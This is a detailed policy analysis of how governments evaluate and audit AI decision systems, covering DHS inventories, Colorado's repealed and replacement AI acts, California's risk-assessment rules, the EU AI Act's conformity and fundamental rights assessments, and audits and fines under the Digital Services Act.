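Several changes in the July update made the public record less detailed. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had written about safeguards. ICE reclassified a licence plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Small, short pilots are exempt from most of the duties.

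ICE also retired two high-impact systems. One, the Hurricane Score, had been used since 2019 to rate how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond, on a scale of 1 to 5. The other scored job applicants' CVs, and ICE had started using it in January, before completing the required tests. The deadline may have prompted ICE to drop them, but DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found that the department had left 66 AI uses out of its public inventory without formal justification. Before officials had approved the legally required privacy assessment, the department's immigration service also expanded its tool for flagging asylum applications nationwide, according to records obtained under freedom of information law.

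In September 2026 a new DHS directive let the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule. He objected that the officer needs no independent review, does not have to tell Congress or the public, and can leave the waiver in place indefinitely (Wilkinson, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026).

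Sanders and Schneier want the United States to adopt risk assessments like Canada's and to add a public comment period, which Canada lacks. Published scores would make it easier to challenge a downgrade in a system's risk rating, but they would not solve the main problem at DHS, where the officials who want to use a system also decide which rules apply to it.

### Conditions in government contracts

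Governments can also require evaluation in their contracts with suppliers, without needing a new law or a regulator. A supplier that refuses can lose the sale, and one that agrees but doesn't comply can lose payment or the whole contract.

Canada's directive requires departments that buy proprietary software for automated decisions to obtain every released version. They must also keep the right to test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders examine the software. New York's law gives auditors no such right.

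OMB issued a second memorandum, on buying AI, in April 2025. It directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks and help them meet the duties for high-impact uses. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on the government's non-public data without permission.

These contract conditions bind suppliers that no AI statute covers. Those set by large buyers may also change a product for all customers, because a company may not want to maintain a separate version for the government. But usually only the agency can enforce the conditions, since the people the system affects are not parties to the contract. An agency that depends on one supplier, or likes a tool's results, has little reason to cancel the contract.

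Purchasing conditions can also change with the government. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that meet his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing its model if the agency cancels over a breach of these terms. Supporters see the order as protection against political bias, while critics see it as political control over what models produce. The order shows that an administration can attach a real penalty to purchasing conditions if it wants to.

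### Colorado's 2024 act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. The act, SB 24-205, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions, including those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care.

Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. In the hiring example, the software firm would have had to give employers information about the program's data, limits and risks. The employer would have had to:

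- run a risk management programme;
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system;
- tell applicants about the system, and give those it rejected the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human;
- report any algorithmic discrimination it discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid the risk programme and the assessments under certain conditions.

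Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law. He could demand the impact assessments, but the public could not obtain them from him. Rejected applicants could not sue under the act, although they could still use ordinary discrimination law.

The act required companies to evaluate their systems and imposed something close to a duty to achieve certain results. Its definition of discrimination included unlawful differences in impact, intended or not. But companies only had to take reasonable care and did not have to guarantee equal outcomes. If a company carried out the required procedures, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

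### Legal protection for following the NIST framework

Colorado also offered protection to companies that used the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published this voluntary guide in January 2023. It advises organisations to assign responsibility for AI risks, identify them in context, measure them and act on them.

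A company that followed the framework had a defence only if it had also found the violation itself, through testing, user feedback or an internal review, and corrected it. This gave companies a reason to look for problems and eased the fear of lawsuits that apparently kept some New York employers from publishing their audits.

Texas adopted a similar defence in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. The defence protects a company that discovers its own violation and substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. The duty is much narrower than Colorado's was, because Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in impact alone does not prove intent.

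Both defences are difficult to apply because NIST's framework is a guide to management and sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio that a product must meet. Two companies could follow it equally well, yet one could accept a disparity that the other would consider intolerable. A court would have to decide how much compliance was enough. Colorado's requirement to correct the violation reduced this problem, since a company could not rely on good paperwork alone.

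### The campaign against Colorado's act

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. He objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, and worried that different laws in each state would hold back innovation. He preferred a national law.

Business groups argued that terms such as "substantial factor" were too vague, that yearly assessments would be expensive for smaller companies, and that discrimination was already illegal. Developers and deployers disagreed about which of them should be liable when a system discriminated. Civil rights groups, consumer advocates and unions replied that existing law did little to help people who did not know that software had assessed them. They argued that companies had to examine their systems because applicants could not.

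Legislators tried and failed to amend the act in May 2025. They tried again at a special session in August, but could not agree on liability and postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026.

The federal government was meanwhile trying to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws they considered onerous. He criticised Colorado's act by name in the order, claiming it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups.

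An executive order cannot repeal a state law. It can make keeping one more expensive, both in lost grants and in legal fees.

In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the act. It argued that Colorado was violating the First Amendment by forcing developers to adopt the state's views on discrimination and to publish statements about their systems. Nonnecke had raised a similar objection to compulsory disclosure in 2023. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because its definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity.

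No court ruled on these arguments before legislators replaced the act in May 2026. Federal pressure and the lawsuit probably made a quick compromise more attractive, but they do not fully explain the retreat. Governor Polis and local businesses had wanted changes since 2024, and a working group he convened had proposed a replacement in March, before xAI sued.

### What remains in Colorado from January 2027

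The new act, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duties that would have made companies evaluate their systems but keeps most of their duties to tell individuals about a decision.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Risk management programme | Yes | Removed |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Removed |
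| Developer's information for deployers | Yes | Kept in a narrower form |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Kept |
| Explanation, correction of data and human review after an adverse decision | Yes | Kept, with changes |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a chance for companies to correct violations first |

The NIST defence was also removed, because the duty of care it qualified no longer existed. Companies must keep records showing that they complied, and existing discrimination law still applies to decisions made with AI.

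Businesses get simpler rules that do not require them to predict every discriminatory effect. Individuals also benefit, because a rejected applicant who learns that the software misread her employment dates can have the mistake corrected. A yearly assessment might never have led to that correction.

But an explanation to one applicant does not reveal a pattern. Suppose the hiring program passes 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women. Each rejected woman may receive an accurate explanation, such as too few years of continuous work, without learning that the way the program counts career breaks excludes women more often. Someone has to compare the results for the whole group to find this, and the new act no longer requires the employer to do so.

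The 2024 act might not have worked as intended either, because companies could have written assessments that nobody read and the attorney general might have lacked the staff to check them. Colorado repealed the duties before any company had to comply, so the episode is evidence about the politics of impact assessments but not about their effects.

### California's privacy rules

California addressed a similar subject through privacy law. Its privacy agency adopted rules on risk assessments and automated decisions that took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses that exceed certain thresholds for revenue or the amount of personal data they handle, and they protect job applicants and employees as well as customers.

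A business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision about someone's job, housing, education, health care or finances, and before certain other activities, such as selling personal data. If the activity began before 2026 and is still going on, the business has until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

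The assessment describes why the business needs the data, how the system's output affects the decision, what harm could result and which safeguards the business will use. A company that supplies decision-making technology trained on personal data must give its customers the facts they need for their own assessments. In the hiring example, this requirement would help with the problem that New York left to private contracts.

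The rules count technology as automated decision-making only if it replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business can avoid that category by having a person make the decision, but that person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who never opens applications scoring below 50 would probably not meet this test. The test is stricter than the one that lets DHS exempt a tool because officers review its output, but an inspector would still have to find out what reviewers do in practice.

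Separate duties on automated decisions, including notice, access to information and in many cases a way to opt out, apply from 1 January 2027.

By 1 April 2028, businesses must tell the privacy agency how many assessments they completed in 2026 and 2027 and which kinds of personal data were involved, but they do not have to file the assessments themselves. An executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the information is correct. The agency and the state's attorney general can demand a full assessment, which the business must supply within 30 days. The public has no right to see it. Canada publishes assessments but leaves enforcement to the government that uses the systems.

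Confidentiality may encourage a business to write candidly, since competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers will not automatically receive the document. But it also makes enforcement depend on how often officials ask to see the assessments. Officials will not be able to tell from the summaries which assessments are poor, so they will need complaints, random checks or a focus on particular industries to decide which ones to request.

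An assessment that finds serious risks does not automatically stop a business from using a system. An earlier draft would have prohibited processing personal data when the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. After businesses objected, the agency made preventing such processing the goal of an assessment rather than a requirement. The agency can fine a business that skips the assessment or leaves out required information, but a business that honestly records a serious risk and goes ahead may have complied with this part of the rules.

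## Conformity and rights assessments under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring and credit-scoring programs much as the EU regulates lifts and medical devices. Before selling such a program, the developer must complete a conformity assessment and give it the CE marking, which signals that a product meets EU requirements. Some organisations that use these programs must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

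None of these duties applies yet, so they have no enforcement record. They were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them a few weeks before. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

### Which systems are high-risk

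The duties cover "high-risk" AI. This includes safety components of products such as medical devices, if the law on those products requires an outside check. It also includes uses listed in an annex to the Act, which cover biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

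A developer can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions. Software that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or finances. A program that scores job applicants is therefore high-risk however little weight recruiters give the score, whereas coverage under New York's law depends on that weight.

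Developers that use the exemption must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry, which no longer includes a summary of those reasons. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. Outsiders will see which legal condition the developer relies on but will have little to help them judge whether it applies.

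A deployer can also legally become the developer. If the bank's personnel department starts ranking job applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, the bank has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and takes on all the duties of a high-risk system's developer. The chatbot's original developer must then supply documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, as a careful developer will probably do in its terms of use.

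### What the developer must do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the duties in their current form. The software firm in the hiring example would have to take seven steps.

1. Manage risks. The firm must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must test the program against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand. Recruiters who stop opening low-scoring applications are a foreseeable problem, so the firm could not confine itself to testing the software alone.

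2. Check the data. Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the program will assess. The firm must look for bias and try to correct it. It may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this if no other data would work, under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

3. Write the documentation. A technical file must show how the program meets the requirements. The instructions must tell the bank how accurate the program is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The program must also keep automatic logs.

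4. Design for human oversight. The bank's staff must be able to understand the program's limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from their faces at a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

5. Complete the conformity assessment. The firm then signs a declaration that the program meets the requirements, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and adds the CE marking. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

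6. Register itself and the program in the EU database.

7. Monitor the program after sale. If the firm has reason to think the program breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The bank must also follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the program.

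These steps give the bank the kind of evidence New York employers have to negotiate for. The Act also requires more than evaluation. The program must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. But the Act gives no figures for either, so the software firm picks its own thresholds, and a regulator who disagrees must show why an impact ratio of, say, 0.70 is inappropriate for this program.

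### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Developers may assess most of the listed uses themselves. The table follows Article 43 of the Act.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the developer has fully applied official standards, in which case it may assess the system itself |
| The other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration | The developer |
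| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, which may be a notified body |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public regulator does the assessment instead of a notified body. The 2026 amendment confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

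Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the self-assessment procedure. The developer verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical file against the requirements, and checks that its design process matches the file. Nobody outside the company has to review this before the program goes on sale. Buyers can check the CE marking, which carries an identification number if a notified body took part.

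Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and there may be too few notified bodies that understand AI to examine every hiring program in Europe. Outside assessment also has weaknesses, since the developer chooses and pays the notified body, and notified bodies have approved medical implants that later harmed patients. Still, the software firm has an obvious interest in finding that its own program passes. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law. It must consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

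### Official standards and the ISO certificate

The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn words like "appropriate" into something a developer can test. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. If the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A regulator can still challenge the system, but has to overcome that presumption.

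The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, a year before legislators adopted the Act, and wanted them by April 2025. They were not ready when the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The drafting committees need broad agreement among delegates from many countries, and the Act's text changed while they were working. The subject is also unusually hard to standardise because some of the questions, such as how far a program's error rates may differ between men and women, are partly political. If the standards do not arrive or deal poorly with fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications".

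Because standards are lacking, a developer of facial recognition software must have a notified body assess it. A developer of hiring software may assess its own program whether or not standards exist, and without them it uses the Act's general wording as the measure.

Some companies instead point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how organisations manage AI. To get the certificate, a company must show an outside certifier that it has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses the effects of its systems and reviews its own procedures. The certificate applies only to the parts of the company and the activities listed on it.

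The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is useful evidence of organised management, and the software firm could reuse much of the paperwork for the quality management system the Act requires. But like the NIST framework, the standard sets no minimum impact ratio, so the certificate does not prove that a particular program is accurate or fair. The certificate also does not create the legal presumption of conformity, because the standard is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

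### A bank's fundamental rights impact assessment

Conformity assessment happens before the developer knows exactly how each customer will use the system. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for all the listed uses except critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

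An ordinary private employer is not on this list, so the bank would have to do a rights assessment for a program that scores borrowers but not for one that scores job applicants.

Suppose a bank buys a program that scores applications for personal loans from 0 to 100. *Article 27* of the EU AI Act lists six things the bank's fundamental rights impact assessment must contain. The bank's answers here are invented.

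| Required content | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | The bank approves scores above 70 and refuses those below 40. Loan officers decide the rest. |
| How long and how often | For three years, on about 2,000 applications a week |
| Which people it is likely to affect | All applicants, especially young people and recent immigrants, who have short credit histories |
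| Specific risks of harm to them | The program may refuse people who would have repaid. The developer's instructions report more such errors for recent immigrants. |
| Human oversight | An officer reviews a refusal if the applicant asks, and can reverse it |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs | Stop automatic refusals, review past cases and handle complaints through a named manager |

The bank then sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. For credit scoring, this will usually be the authority that supervises the bank's finances. It already knows how to examine banks' risk models, but it may be more used to checking whether borrowers repay than who is refused credit.

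The bank could learn something from the assessment that the developer could not have known, such as how rarely applicants ask for a review. The assessment also has limits. Suppose that, according to the instructions, the program refuses an estimated 8 per cent of all applicants who would have repaid, but 20 per cent of recent immigrants who would have. If 1,000 recent immigrants who would have repaid apply in a year, the bank would wrongly refuse 200 of them, compared with 80 at the general rate. Article 27 requires the bank to describe this risk and plan a response, but it sets no maximum for the difference and does not make the bank wait for approval.

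Other rules might still stop the bank. Discrimination law applies, and the developer may have broken its own duties by selling the program. The Act requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think normal use endangers people's rights beyond an acceptable level. But a bank counts as meeting the Act's monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in financial services law, so it is unclear how much that duty adds for credit scoring.

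Article 27 does not require the bank to consult borrowers or publish the assessment. The bank may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the developer, and since the 2026 amendment it can include or cite parts of its data protection impact assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but it could also encourage banks to copy text about data security into a document that should be about refused loans.

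Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 fundamental rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others as well. They also highlight people who face several disadvantages at once. The bank's table lists young people and recent immigrants separately, so it could miss a problem that mainly affects young immigrants. New York's auditors, by contrast, must calculate results for some combined groups.

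### Inspections, complaints and access for equality bodies

The Act gives regulators much better access to evidence than New York's auditors have. National authorities can demand a developer's technical documentation and training data and, under narrower conditions, its source code. The 2026 amendment gives the European Commission's AI Office its own powers. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, bring in independent experts and order a company to explain its system.

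The AI Office supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a company like OpenAI sold a hiring program based on its own model, the Office would supervise the company, while a national authority would supervise a bank using the program. The two regulators would need to share evidence to find out whether a bad result came from the software or from the recruiters. The amendment requires them to cooperate and gives the Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request.

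During an investigation, a company can offer commitments that the AI Office makes binding, similar to a consent order. The Office can fine a company that breaks its commitments, and must publish its decision.

Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. A bank that uses a high-risk system to assess borrowers must tell them so, which leaves them better placed to complain than Rite Aid's customers were. But a borrower who is refused still cannot see whether the system refuses people like her more often than others.

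Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights are better placed to find such patterns. Under Article 77, they can obtain the documents they need for their work, such as the bank's rights assessment or the software firm's test results. If the documents are not enough, the authorities can ask for technical testing of the system.

The 2026 amendment makes these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. A single channel may spare companies from answering several regulators separately. It also adds an intermediary, and the authority may be slow or short of staff, although it must respond "without undue delay". Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

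### Fines and the gap for Article 27

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces the amended rules on penalties. Under Article 99(4), a developer that breaks its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to deployers that break their general duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million.

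Article 27 is not on that list, so the penalty for skipping a rights assessment depends on national law. Under Article 99(1), each member state must set penalties for every infringement. These must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but states can choose fines, warnings or other measures. One country could fine a bank millions of euros for skipping the assessment, while another could start with a warning. A bank operating in both would have less reason to do careful work in the country that starts with a warning.

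Some other penalties partly fill the gap. A bank that gives a regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. Data protection authorities can also fine a bank for failing to do a required data protection impact assessment, which covers some of the same issues.

The AI Office can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent for a breach of any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. This power could cover Article 27, but it will rarely apply to banks, because the Office has no authority over a deployer that bought its system from an unrelated company, and national supervisors retain authority over the credit-scoring systems that banks develop themselves.

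### The argument over the delay

In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available. The member states and the European Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations. Under the Commission's plan, companies would have been surer of having standards to follow. But many of the experts who draft standards work for companies the Act will regulate, and a flexible date would have given them less reason to hurry. With fixed dates, the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

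The practical case for postponement was that the standards were missing and some countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise the Act. Without a delay, companies would have paid for compliance work before knowing what regulators would accept, and might have had to redo it once the standards appeared. Small firms would probably have suffered most because they have fewer lawyers to interpret general wording.

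However, developers can legally comply without harmonised standards if they document another way of meeting the requirements. The delay means that job applicants and borrowers will wait sixteen months longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time have gained little from it. Waiting for standards was also a weaker reason to postpone the rights assessment, in which deployers mostly describe their own procedures and the people those procedures affect.

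The delay also makes more systems exempt. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 can stay outside the rules, while one first sold a month later must comply. New copies of the older program can also stay outside the rules, even if they are sold years later. The exemption extends to deployers, so a bank using an older credit-scoring program does not have to do a rights assessment. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private companies have no deadline.

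Many AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long. But it still gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the product fairer.

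## Independent audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their effects on society every year and to pay an outside auditor to check their compliance. These duties are in force, unlike the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Companies published the first audits in late 2024 and the second a year later. Some of the 2026 reports were still missing at the start of December. The reports cover AI mainly through recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees.

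The duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the duties itself. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court, lost, and have appealed, according to *Digital Services Act*, a law professor's summary (Peers, 2026).

### The yearly cycle

1. Assess the risks (Article 34). The company must analyse the "systemic risks" that arise from its service's design, algorithms and use. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. It must also do an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

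2. Reduce the risks (Article 35). The company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing how its recommender system ranks posts.

3. Commission an audit (Article 37). An independent auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the first two steps.

4. Respond to the audit. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends improvements and the company has a month to write an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures.

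5. Publish the results (Article 42). The risk assessment, the audit and the company's response must be public within three months of the company receiving the audit. The company can remove confidential information from the public versions.

6. Give researchers data (Article 40). This duty applies all year. Researchers can study data that is already public on the platform, and those whom a national regulator has vetted can request internal data. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, describe the detailed rules on vetted access, which the Commission adopted in July 2025.

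Article 34 requires companies to evaluate, while Article 35 comes closer to requiring results, because the measures they take have to work. But Article 35 doesn't state how many users may see a fraudulent advertisement before a company has broken the law.

### What auditors must test

The Commission set out the auditors' tasks in a delegated regulation, a set of detailed rules that the Act authorised it to write. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. For each duty, they give one of three opinions:

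- Positive: the company complied.
- Positive with comments: the company complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or questions the benchmarks it used.
- Negative: the company did not comply.

One negative finding is generally enough to make the overall opinion negative. Auditors who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

The Act gives auditors good access to evidence. Companies must let them see all relevant data, enter the premises and question staff. The rules on independence are weaker. An auditor cannot audit a company to which it sold related services in the previous year, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the company chooses the auditor and can choose another one the following year. Under Facebook's second privacy order in the United States, by contrast, the FTC and an independent board committee must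 approve the company's choice.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, points out that the delegated regulation requires auditors to analyse algorithms but to test them only if the auditors have reasonable doubts. Auditors must judge whether a company's risk assessment was diligent and its safeguards effective, yet most of the regulation's detailed instructions concern the procedure the company followed.

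The standard auditors should apply is also in dispute. A company tells its auditor which benchmarks it uses, such as how many hours count as "prompt". Deloitte, which performs these audits, reads the final regulation as letting auditors comment on those benchmarks but not replace them with their own, as many platforms and audit firms had requested. Holznagel argues that auditors can use a benchmark for measurement but not to decide what the law means. Otherwise, they would be checking whether a company complies with its own interpretation of the Act.

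When the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, its contract left legal interpretation to Facebook's parent company, Meta, and Holznagel found no instance of EY challenging Meta's reading. The Act entitles users to a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version of this option did not stay switched on, but EY did not treat this as a problem because it had not asked whether the law required the setting to persist.

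### What the audit reports found

EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited platforms including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which also sells New York's bias audits, audited Wikipedia. Many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

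KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. Positive findings on individual duties rose from 72 to 79 per cent, and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. These percentages appear to exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so they probably make the results look more complete than they were.

In the second round, 19 of 23 services still received a negative overall opinion. Only the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one. Wikipedia had no negative findings in the first round but the highest share of any service in the second, although it kept the same auditor. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published an audit by December 2025.

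The table shows the second-round opinions on risk assessment and mitigation.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how recommender systems and other factors affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | None |
| Take effective measures against the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

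Companies did best on record-keeping, which is also the easiest duty to check. On the other three duties, auditors gave no conclusion for about one service in six.

Most of these gaps follow from guidance by the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, KPMG and Deloitte. It advises auditors to withhold judgement in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both firms argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

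The guidance leaves the audits with the least content on the issues that most concern the Commission. EY's statement that Facebook had cooperated fully weakens the auditors' argument, because it suggests that EY was not denied evidence. FTI also gave opinions on X while the Commission was investigating it, so auditors can give opinions during an investigation.

Auditors also mostly checked procedures. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube used to score its risks, but apparently did not form its own view of those risks. It expressly gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in other reports. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found that audit firms approached recommender systems differently because they had no common standards, so the results depended partly on which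 firm a company hired.

Clearer standards may already be helping. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their practices with those guidelines. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would threaten adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

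### X's recommender system

In the first audit of X, FTI tested the company's account of how its recommender system contributed to systemic risks. FTI found basic gaps in that account and in X's analysis of its content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed the data risks in a separate document but did not produce it.

FTI also examined X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but recommends them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI thought X should also have assessed the harm these posts could do by staying up. FTI gave X negative opinions on its duties to assess how its systems influence risks and to reduce those risks. No other auditor gave a negative opinion on these duties in the first round.

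X refused to carry out the recommendations. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. The Act allows this, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so its report did not establish whether X had fixed the gaps. All its conclusions on individual duties were positive, some with comments, but it gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations.

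X's 2026 risk assessment raises a similar problem about who defines the risk. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but according to Scott and Jahangir, it mostly treated them as content that people make elsewhere and then post on X.

### Fines and the evidence behind them

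A negative audit does not carry a fine. The Commission must investigate and prove a breach itself before it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments before the final decision.

| Company and date | Outcome | Subject | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120 million fine | Misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles for researchers | The Commission's investigation, which began in 2023 |
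| Temu, May 2026 | €200 million fine | Inadequate assessment of the risk of illegal products | Test purchases, information from customs and product safety authorities, and Temu's own risk assessment |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million fine | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products | The Commission's investigation |
| Meta, December 2026 | Preliminary finding, no fine yet | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of fraudulent advertisements | The Commission's investigation, including four years of Meta's risk assessments |

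Complaints may have helped start some of these cases, but the evidence came mainly from official inquiries. The audits could have contributed little to the three fines. The Commission published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, before any company had published an audit. Temu had not published one by the end of 2025. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, but gave no opinion on the risk duties whose breach later led to the €550 million fine.

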